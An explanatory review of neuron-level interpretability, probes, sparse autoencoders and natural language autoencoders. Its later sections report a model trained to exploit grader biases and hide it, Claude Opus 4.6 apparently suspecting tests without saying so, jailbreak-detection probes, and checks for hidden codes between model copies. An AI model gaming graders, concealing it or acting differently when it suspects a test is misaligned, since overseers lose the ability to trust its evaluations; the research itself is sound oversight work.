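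This procedure assumes that single neurons are sensible things to describe. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason why they might be. The nonlinear function in an MLP acts on each neuron separately, which distinguishes neurons from other directions in activation space. The residual stream has no such special directions. Rotating all its vectors and adjusting the weights to match would leave the model's outputs unchanged but alter what each entry in those vectors means. Because of the MLP's nonlinearity, training tends somewhat to align features with neurons, but this isn't guaranteed.

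In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write and test a description of every neuron in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 first read the passages that activated a neuron most strongly, with the activations marked, and wrote a short description. It then predicted the neuron's activation at each token from the description and the unmarked text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so a perfect description would score 1. Most descriptions scored poorly. They reported more than 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, but said that most of those neurons were not very interesting.

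Even descriptions with high scores often failed a stricter test. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) counted about 1,700 neurons with scores of 0.8 or above, 0.6% of the total, and tested the descriptions of 300 of them. For each description, another language model listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each one in a sentence. On average, the neuron was active on 64% of these. Of the strings in a large body of text that did activate the neuron, only 50% fit the description. One neuron, described as responding to colour words, was active in a sentence about violet and pink but not on "magenta", and was also active in a sentence about a woman opening a bakery. Among the 300 neurons, the original score was almost unrelated to the results of this test (a correlation of −0.1).

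The problem lies in how OpenAI chose the passages. Each score came from ten of them, five with the highest activations and five drawn at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000", with the description "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the description is wrong, but the score will suffer only if "2001" turns up in one of the five random passages. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of that is

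1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵ ≈ 0.005

and the faulty description gets full marks 199 times out of 200.

### What the top passages leave out

Twenty passages out of a million are the most extreme 0.002% of the record. They do not show what the neuron does at moderate levels, which are far more common. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), describes a neuron that activates most strongly on the *Titanic* and more weakly on stories of voyages in general, steam engines and other technology of the period. "The *Titanic*" is therefore a good description of only its strongest activations.

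What a neuron seems to respond to also depends on the text used to test it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) compared the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly in each of four collections of text. Neuron 221 seemed to respond to song titles in one collection, dates in another, and something else in a third. On average, they found 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. A researcher with only one of the collections would probably have reported a neuron with a single clear meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to how small a part of possible English any ordinary collection covers. They also tested random directions, which mix many neurons in arbitrary proportions, and found that the top sentences looked about as meaningful as those for single neurons. People are good at finding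 a theme in twenty sentences, so a convincing theme is weak evidence that the neuron is a natural unit.

### Probes

Instead of starting with a neuron and looking for a property, a researcher can start with a property, such as whether the text is French, and train a probe to find it. The simplest probe computes

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

where the a's are activations, and training picks the w's and b so that the score is high on French text and low on everything else. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) restricts the probe to a few neurons, which helps to show how concentrated the information is. It covers more than 100 properties in seven models of up to 6.9 billion weights. One neuron it displays is active on French and can be understood alone. Another is active on six unrelated strings of words.

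Information is often spread so widely that almost any group of neurons carries enough to recognise a concept. Huang and colleagues trained probes to recognise the concept named in a description and scored them by F1, which combines the two percentages from their earlier test into one number between 0 and 1. The probes scored 0.73 using the 16 neurons whose descriptions best matched the concept, and 0.69 using 16 neurons picked at random from a layer.

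A probe can decode a property that the network doesn't use, partly because the probe has its own weights, which need not resemble the weights the network applies to the same activations. Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 3 on French text and 1 on English, but their outgoing weights are exactly opposite. A probe on either neuron separates the languages perfectly. But the second neuron subtracts from the residual stream whatever the first adds, so the later layers receive nothing from the pair.

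Huang and colleagues used activation patching to test whether GPT-2's neurons did what their descriptions suggested. They gave the model prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", which it completes correctly, and replaced the activation of a supposed year neuron with its value from a prompt about a different year. If the model relied on that neuron for the year, its answer should have changed to match the other prompt. They found no evidence that the neurons played this role. They changed only one neuron at a time, so the model might still have relied on many year neurons together, but nobody could use a single neuron's description to work out which value to change to get a different year.

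### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Some neurons are hard to describe because the inputs that activate them most strongly have nothing obvious in common. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. The best-known example, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

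The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network has more features to represent than it has neurons and stores them in overlapping combinations. Suppose that a network has two neurons for three features: the text is Korean (K), a web request (R) or a citation (C). It can give the features three directions, 120 degrees apart:

K = (0.5, 0.87)

R = (0.5, −0.87)

C = (−1, 0)

The first number is the feature's contribution to the first neuron, and the second is its contribution to the second neuron. Activations in this toy network can be negative. When several features are present, their contributions add up. To check for a feature, a later component multiplies each stored activation by the feature's number for that neuron, adds the two results, and replaces a negative total with zero.

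| Features present | Stored activations | Reading for K | Reading for R | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | (0.5, 0.87) | 1 | −0.5, so 0 | −0.5, so 0 |
| K and R | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1, so 0 |
| K, R and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is present, the readings are correct, because setting negative numbers to zero removes the overlap. When two are present, each reads at half its proper strength. When all three are present, their contributions cancel, and the network cannot distinguish a passage with all three features from one with none. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. How much it matters depends on how often features occur together. If features occur independently and each is present 1% of the time, interference affects a present feature only about 2% of the time, compared with 75% if each is present half the time.

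In a recording study, the first neuron would have an activation of 0.5 on both Korean text and web requests, so the passages that activate it most would be a mix of the two. The three features are clear, but they lie along directions that neither neuron shows by itself.

Elhage and colleagues found that small networks learn such arrangements through training. A network with two dimensions for five features stored only the two most important when all five were frequently present. When the features were rare, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the step that sets negative numbers to zero, storing extra features never helped. The experiments show that superposition can happen, but Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear" how far this carries over to real networks.

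*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues against treating polysemanticity and superposition as the same thing, as people often do. Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, and superposition is one possible cause. Bricken and colleagues give an example of another. A model has a single neuron, either on or off, and faces four equally common situations, A to D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model gets A right and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training favours the lower loss, so it will produce a neuron that mixes A with B however unrelated they are. The features don't overlap, because only one is present at a time.

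### Why researchers turned away from neurons

By 2023, the evidence against neurons as the unit of analysis looked strong. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, says that by its most generous measure about 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons were interpretable. He also recalls that in the small model Bricken and colleagues studied, the median neuron scored 0 on a scale that went up to 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Bricken and colleagues had also trained models so sparse that superposition was impossible, and the neurons were still polysemantic, for the reason in the example above. They concluded that the neuron was the wrong unit and used sparse autoencoders to look for better ones, and much of the field followed.

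OpenAI found that GPT-4 described neurons less well than people did, that larger models wrote better descriptions, and that scores rose when the neurons used a different nonlinear function. So some of the failure was due to the model that wrote the descriptions, and some to the design of the network under study. Nobody knew how much of the failure would remain if both improved.

### The case for neurons in 2026

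Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, concluded in his October essay that the field, himself included, had misread the early evidence. He and his colleagues examined neurons in Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights. Neurons in recent models multiply a gate by another value that may be negative, so their output can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata calls these two directions the neuron's poles. From preliminary audits, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

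The 90% figure refers to poles, so a neuron with one function at each end counts as two clean poles even if the two functions are unrelated.

Much of the essay concerns InceptionV1, where the idea of polysemantic neurons took hold. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had seemed interpretable. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements that help deep networks learn, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99% to 100% of the last layer easily interpretable. A shortage of neurons therefore can't explain why the original was so hard to interpret, which is a serious problem for the superposition account, at least for this network. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest networks covered broader categories, rather than packing unrelated things together and becoming the hardest to interpret, as superposition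 would predict. For example, one neuron responded to all kinds of car, where a bigger network had a neuron for each kind.

Cammarata also re-examined the circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019 and presented as their example of superposition. A car detector seemed to spread its output over a set of dog neurons, which they interpreted as a way of storing "car" until later neurons read it back out. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit that fits the pattern. This removes the main example of superposition in vision models, but it matters less for language models, which have to handle far more rare facts and phrases.

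For the mixtures that remain, he proposes a process called recursive generalisation, in which a neuron develops new triggers from earlier ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In the finished neuron, "iy" and "do it yourself" look unrelated, but the training history shows how one led to the other. This explains why the triggers share a neuron without making them easier to predict. Even someone who knew about "iy" and recursive generalisation would be unlikely to guess "do it yourself".

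In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. At every token, they kept the most active 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%. If the loss had been 2.0, that increase would lower the typical probability of the correct token from 13.5% to 12.8%. The model's predictions therefore depend mostly on the strong activations, which partly answers the objection that a neuron's top passages leave out its weak ones.

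To find out what the strong activations were for, Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier components drove each one and which later components used it, and grouped activations with similar traces into "modes". Passages that look unrelated can belong to the same mode if the network handles them the same way. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered overwhelmingly more than the rest, but some were polysemantic even by this standard.

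Finally, they had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions, and tested these in several ways:

- **Detection.** Another model read a description and judged whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** The experimenters removed the neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then supplied activations that another model had guessed from the description. For strong activations, the guesses undid 73% of the damage that the test could have restored.
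- **Writing new text.** Using the descriptions, the agents wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Simulation is a big advance on OpenAI's 2023 score because it measures whether the guessed activations have the same effect on the network as the real ones. Detection against random text is a much easier test. EleutherAI, a research group that has studied the same scoring problem for sparse autoencoder features, points out that random counterexamples are a weak test of whether a description is too broad. "Boats" would score well as a description of the *Titanic* neuron because random passages are rarely about boats. Passages about the *Lusitania* and the *Mary Rose* would be a harder test. Writing new text shows that the description names something that activates the neuron, but other things may activate it too.

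### What neurons write

All the work described so far sorts neurons largely by what activates them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, study what neurons output. An active neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. They used the Jacobian lens to work out which words each vector favours. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe this method as reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers.

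One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both on prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Judged only by its inputs, the neuron looks polysemantic, and the automatic description of when it is active does not mention the name. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

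This shows that some of the apparent disorder came from looking only at inputs, but it doesn't make the inputs any simpler. Predicting when the "John" neuron will next be active still requires the list of Johns.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons as detectors of harmful text in a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They chose the neurons by what activates them and what they output, without training on labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is roughly what one would expect if single neurons carry information about harm and other neurons carry additional information about it.

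### Larger models need more neurons per token

The result that 7.8% of neurons nearly suffice came from a single model. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), repeated the measurement on 23 models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. It looked for the smallest share of neurons that kept the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. In dense models, which use all their neurons on every token, that share fell with size in all four families tested. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest.

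The largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so a smaller share of its neurons is still a much larger number.

| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
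| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Both sides can be right, because individual neurons may become easier to interpret while the explanation of any one prediction gets longer. The length matters more to someone trying to follow how a model chose a word, and 286,000 neurons for one token is far more than a person could go through.

inneratom-ai also found that the 7.8% depends on what one counts. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. With the shared expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. A more efficient rule, which ranks all the neurons together instead of layer by layer, needs 12%.

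In a mixture-of-experts model, neurons in the experts look very selective, but they receive only the tokens that the router sends them. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens in two such models with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from the sorting. This may not apply to the model Goodfire tested, where the router's choice of expert depends much less on which token it receives, and inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on that model.

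### What counts as one job

The 1.7% and 90% figures measure different things, so the difference between them does not show a fifty-fold improvement from seven years of development in models or three years of development in tools. OpenAI's figure came from an automatic procedure run on every neuron in GPT-2 XL, while Cammarata's is an estimate from audits of selected poles in a much newer model. A pole can have one main job in his sense and still have a description that would fail the tests of Huang and colleagues, because "one job with small related offshoots" allows activations that the description does not mention.

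Cammarata acknowledges that the share depends on how weak activations are treated, how deep the layer is, and what counts as one thing, such as whether similar idioms in two languages belong together. In the sets he has examined in more detail, counting only strong activations, closer to 97% of neurons are something other than arbitrary mixtures. He thinks a single score is of limited use and that the reason things share a neuron matters more.

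*NeuronScope* (2026) gives a very different impression because it assumes from the start that a neuron's top passages may be a mixture. It sorts them into groups by meaning and describes each group separately. In one setting, it finds about five groups per neuron. Those five groups and the one job Cammarata describes could easily belong to the same neuron. For example, a program that groups passages by topic would separate the *Titanic*, ocean voyages and steam engines, while a person who had seen all three might write "the age of steamships".

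One way to settle whether the neuron has one job or three is to test how well a reader can predict its activations on new text from each description. If "the age of steamships" works as well as the three separate descriptions, the neuron has one job for practical purposes, but if the reader keeps needing the extra details, it has three. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90% figure, but as of early December 2026 nobody had published such a study.

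The new text should also be of an unfamiliar kind. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, raised much the same worry that Bolukbasi and colleagues had raised about BERT. Researchers want to understand a model's insides mainly because models behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar situations. The post therefore recommends tests on gibberish, on made-up patterns that the model must learn from the prompt, and on prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. It also suggests a good minimum standard: an explanation of the neurons should tell you more about what the model will do than reading the prompt does.

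### What a dictionary of neurons would leave unexplained

Suppose that the 90% figure holds up and that someone publishes a dictionary with an accurate entry for every neuron in a large model, giving what activates it and what it writes. Bricken and colleagues asked for about this much from any set of units. They wanted people to be able to interpret when each unit is active and what its later effects are, and they wanted the units together to account for a good part of what the layer does. The dictionary would be very useful. For example, a researcher who wondered why a model had suddenly mentioned John could look up which neurons had added the name.

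Many entries would not explain what a neuron is for, though. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be part of a sentence counter. Recording what the neuron writes would help to rule out one of these, but later components may use the same vector in different ways, some for the capital letter and others for the count.

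The dictionary would also not cover attention. In the question about the state that contains Dallas, we may be able to tell from the neurons that "Texas" is represented at two positions in the text, but not how attention heads moved it from one to the other.

Descriptions of individual neurons also leave out how the neurons combine. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, which is encouraging because it means a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be readable. But we can't tell from a list of related concepts which ones were needed for the answer, which were backups, or whether some mattered only because others were active too. Tens or hundreds of thousands of neurons are involved for every token, so most of the explanation would have to be about these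 relationships.

The leftovers could also matter. A 2.9% rise in loss is an average over ordinary text, so it could come from slightly lower confidence everywhere or from complete failure on a few rare tasks. The difference is very important to someone checking a model for a rare and dangerous behaviour.

The 6502 chip has a complete public dictionary of this kind, which lists the wire that controls each transistor and the wires that the transistor connects. Jonas and Kording had all this information, but their analyses still did not recover the engineer's explanation. A neuron's entry would be more informative than a transistor's because it would link the neuron to something in the text, but researchers would still have to work out the procedure that the neurons carry out together.

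## Re-describing activations with learned features and text

Researchers can train a second model to rewrite activations in a form people can read, instead of describing neurons one at a time. A sparse autoencoder turns the thousands of numbers in an activation vector into a few dozen active features. A natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, turns the same vector into a few paragraphs of English.

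A description in learned features or text is easier to read than the activations it replaces, but explaining the description may not explain the network. Researchers can measure how much information the description preserves by reconstructing the activations from it and comparing them with the originals. They cannot similarly measure whether the network divides up the information the way the description does, and most of the debate about these methods has been over this question.

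### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let x be the residual stream at one layer and one position in the text. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

where W_e is a matrix of weights, b_e is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list f has one entry for each feature in the dictionary, and the dictionary is usually much longer than x. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original:

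x′ = W_d f + b_d

Each column of W_d is one feature's direction. The rebuilt vector is therefore a constant plus the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its activation. Training adjusts all these weights to lower

loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … )

The first term is the squared distance between the original and the copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ, which researchers choose. Without the penalty, an SAE with a large enough dictionary could reproduce x exactly without making it any easier to read. Designers also fix the length of every direction at 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the activations smaller and the directions longer, without making the activations sparser. Some newer designs, such as TopK, drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations.

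In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on GPT-2 Small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions. The SAEs had between 768 and 98,304 features, and about 40 were active on a typical token.

The loss favors directions that rebuild x sparsely, but it doesn't measure what later layers do with x. If a network stores its features in superposition, those directions might well be the ones it uses, but a low loss doesn't show that they are.

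### What the penalty rewards

Leask and colleagues give an example in which economy leads to the wrong units. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes with six perpendicular directions of length 1, so that on a picture of a blue square

x = blue + square

An SAE with six features can learn these six directions. For a blue square, "blue" and "square" each have an activation of 1, so the penalty is 2λ. An SAE with nine features can instead learn one direction for each combination. Its "blue square" direction is (blue + square)/√2, and an activation of √2 rebuilds x exactly with a penalty of about 1.41λ. A suitable constant in the encoder keeps this feature at zero for blue circles and red squares.

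Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, so their losses differ only in the sparsity penalty, which is lower for the dictionary with nine features. That dictionary merges colour with shape and splits "blue" into three features, although the network represents blue with a single direction.

A related problem arises when one feature never occurs without another. The word "short" always starts with S. Let the first number in x be 1 for any word that starts with S, and the second be 1 only for "short". An SAE could have one feature for each fact. It could also compute

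"starts with S" = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

"short" = ReLU(1.41x₂), with the direction (0.71, 0.71)

| Word | x | Separate features (S, short) | Penalty | Alternative (S, short) | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| snake | (1, 0) | 1, 0 | λ | 1, 0 | λ |
| short | (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 2λ | 0, 1.41 | 1.41λ |

A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations using few active features. It can use fewer if the feature for a particular word also encodes that the word starts with S. The reconstruction can still be perfect, but the general "starts with S" feature does not activate on that word. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) calls this feature absorption, because the narrower feature has absorbed the broader one.

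Chanin and colleagues found this case in an SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B. Feature 6510 looked like a good detector of words starting with S, but it did not activate on "short", where feature 1085 did. The direction of feature 1085 contained about a fifth as much of "starts with S" as that of feature 6510, but its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed roughly the same amount of "starts with S". Ablating feature 1085 badly damaged the model's ability to name the word's first letter. When they first removed the "starts with S" part of its direction, ablating the rest had no significant effect.

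Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Someone who read the top passages for feature 6510 would see only words starting with S and have no reason to suspect that the feature misses some of them. Missing a few such words matters little, but a feature that seems to track deception could have the same kind of gaps.

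### Do the features belong to the network?

If SAEs discovered a network's own units, a larger SAE should contain the same features as a smaller one, plus others. Leask and colleagues tested this by adding features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. Some improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction of the network's activations, which means it had missed something. For example, the SAE with 1,536 features had one for "make sure", and the SAE with 768 had nothing similar. Other features made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated what was already there. Some of these resembled several of the smaller SAE's features, as a feature for "blue square" would resemble separate features for "blue" and "square".

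Leask and colleagues trained a small sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the feature directions of a large one. It broke the large SAE's "Albert Einstein" feature into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. These parts resembled the features of small SAEs trained directly on the network. The small SAEs were therefore incomplete, and the large ones contained features that combined several simpler ones. The researchers found no size that avoided both problems, and recommended choosing a size to suit the task.

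Dictionaries of the same size also differ. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as reappearing if another SAE had a direction within about 46 degrees of it, which is much closer than random directions would be in so many dimensions. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. More training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of the features were still unstable with 10 billion tokens.

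The unstable features were active less often than the stable ones, and their descriptions tended to mention fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Deleting four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to make up for their being active less often, still harmed the model's predictions far less.

As a group, the unstable features occupied nearly the same region of activation space in every SAE, so they were not just noise. Similarly, two people can describe the same positions in a field using different axes, one measuring distances north and east and the other north-east and north-west. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 planted features all lay in one plane. The SAEs kept recovering the plane, but their features pointed in different directions within it. In such a region, a researcher can trust that the information is there,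 but not that any particular feature is a unit of the network.

Gerasimov and colleagues also ran their test on a version of GPT-2 with random weights. Most of the stable features disappeared, so stability distinguishes a trained network from a random one, which the usual description scores often do not do.

SAEs that agree with each other can still be wrong. TopK and a variant called BatchTopK were equally stable on GPT-2, but in a test by Korznikov and colleagues, TopK passed while BatchTopK missed almost all the planted features. Absorption should also be reproducible, since the penalty rewards the same gap every time.

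Korznikov and colleagues found another reason for caution by comparing normal SAEs with partly random ones. In one comparison, they kept every direction random and trained only the encoder. This SAE reproduced 58% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85% for a normal SAE. It also scored lower, about 0.6 against 0.73, on edits such as making a model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. Training the directions therefore helps with both tasks. But the random directions did just as well as trained ones, at 0.70, on a test of whether a single feature could identify a concept. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, one is likely to match the concept by luck. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, and leave open whether SAEs are a good idea.

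An SAE's reconstruction also leaves out part of the original activation. In the SAEs that Leask and colleagues trained, making the dictionary 128 times larger cut this error by only 58%. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) showed in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that a simple linear formula could predict about half of the error vector from the original activation, and that larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same passages as smaller ones. Some of the missing information therefore has a structure that larger dictionaries are slow to capture, and an explanation that lists only the active features omits it.

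### Are SAEs useful anyway?

An imperfect dictionary might still be good enough for practical work. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 by trying to detect when a user is asking a chatbot for something harmful. They trained probes on the activations of Gemma 2 9B using about 4,000 prompts, some with jailbreaks (wording meant to get round a model's safeguards). The main test used other sets of prompts with different jailbreaks, and included requests that only looked harmful, such as an instruction to capitalise a dangerous-sounding text.

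An ordinary linear probe transferred to unfamiliar prompts better than a probe limited to a few meaningful SAE features. The researchers had expected the reverse, because a linear probe can use every dimension of the activations and so might pick up accidental patterns in the training prompts. The linear probe scored over 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where 1 is perfect. No single SAE feature could fit even the training set. A combination of about 20 features fit it and did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Further training of the SAE on chat data closed about half the gap.

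Part of the reason was the error in the SAE's copy of the activations. On familiar prompts, a linear probe trained on the copy scored only 0.002 lower than one trained on the original activations, but on unfamiliar prompts it scored 0.048 lower. The SAE had evidently lost information that mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts. Smith and colleagues also consider the possibility that "harmful intent" is not a simple combination of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have trouble representing it.

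*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) notes that earlier successes, such as removing a bias from a classifier, each came from a single example, with comparisons of varying rigour. The paper tested SAE probes on many datasets, and Smith and colleagues report that the probes rarely beat the alternatives. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers recall being "initially tricked by promising results", which disappeared when they looked hard for a strong alternative.

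The DeepMind project had one clear success. An SAE feature for question marks separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, which led the team to realise that only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the data before training any probes, so the SAE contributed to the linear probe's near-perfect score.

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, and they use this distinction to reconcile the good and bad results. To train a probe, a researcher must already know what to look for and have labelled examples of it. An SAE needs no labels and can reveal a pattern nobody had thought of. This is the strongest argument for SAEs, and it requires less of them, because a feature can point to a real pattern without being one of the network's own units. But SAEs aren't necessarily the only way to find such patterns. Smith and colleagues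 think they could have found the question marks in other ways, given more time.

Even for discovery, there is a lot to read, because an SAE produces a new set of features at every token. In *Turn-Averaged Sparse Autoencoders*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) averaged the residual stream over a whole turn of conversation and trained an SAE on the averages. In one test, the chatbot Qwen wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9. An ordinary SAE's strongest features were about digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE's were about wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model comparing the two kinds of description preferred the averaged features as an account of the whole turn 77% of the time. The averaged features were worse for picking out one turn from ten (74% correct, against 95% for ordinary features), because averaging loses the exact words.

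### Translating activations into English

An SAE feature is a direction in activation space, and someone has to work out what it means. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead describes an activation directly in text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built NLAs for several Claude models (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026).

An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a prompt asking for a description, with the activation h inserted where one of the prompt's token vectors would normally go. It writes a text z of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, never sees h. It reads z, and a learned formula converts its own activation at the end of the text into a guess, h′. The two share a single loss,

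loss = ‖h − h′‖²

Each training step adjusts the reconstructor to bring h′ closer to h. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, in which it tries several descriptions and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A description scores higher the closer h′ is to h.

The loss doesn't require the text to make sense. In early experiments, some verbalizers began producing garbled text while the reconstruction kept improving. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model. They had asked that model to imagine what a language model would be thinking about as it read a passage. They also penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from its starting point. The copies reproduced 30% to 40% of the variation in the activations after the initial training, and 60% to 80% after the full procedure.

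The researchers checked whether the text was informative with five tests in which they could anticipate what an activation should contain. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%. A language model that read the original prompt would probably do well on all five tests, so they show that the descriptions improve but not that they reveal anything hidden.

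Stronger evidence comes from cases where researchers checked a description by other means. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and even before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the prompt. The researchers therefore suspected that somebody had translated training prompts into English and left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

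In another case, Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme after "grab it", and the NLA's description suggested that it planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. The model then ended its line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. The description therefore captured something that influenced the rhyme, but it was not a complete account of the plan.

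NLAs may be most useful for finding what a model represents but does not mention. In 10 of 16 standard evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts had NLA descriptions suggesting that Opus 4.6 suspected a test. In 7 of those 10, its output never mentioned this suspicion. Nobody can verify the suspicion directly, so the researchers tested whether the percentage of flagged transcripts changed as expected. It tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic and to rise when they pushed the activations towards "this is a test". These results support using the percentage for comparisons, but they do not show that a value of 20% means the model suspects a test 20% of the time.

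The NLA also did better than an SAE in an auditing exercise. Researchers had trained a model to exploit known biases in the system that graded it, such as a bias toward chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. AI auditors with an NLA could identify this root cause without access to the training data, but auditors with an SAE could not do so reliably. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the general idea of grader bias. However, the NLA's verbalizer was a copy of the audited model, which had been trained on documents about the biases, so its descriptions might have come partly from that training rather than entirely from the activation.

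### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false sentence

NLA descriptions contain many false statements, and further training did not make these errors rarer. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description included a claim that the text referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle that the passage never mentions.

Training could reward such a claim because the loss measures only the distance between the reconstructed vector and the original activation. If the activation comes from a text about Korean court history, naming a famous chronicle of that court probably helps the reconstructor get close, perhaps closer than a vaguer but more accurate phrase would. The false description would then have the lower loss.

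The two copies could also develop a shared code. If the verbalizer always wrote "Tuesday" for Thursday and the reconstructor always undid the swap, the loss would be no higher. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, which is good evidence against a code hidden in the wording or the order. These tests would not expose a consistent swap of meanings, because translating "Tuesday" as *mardi* preserves the swap.

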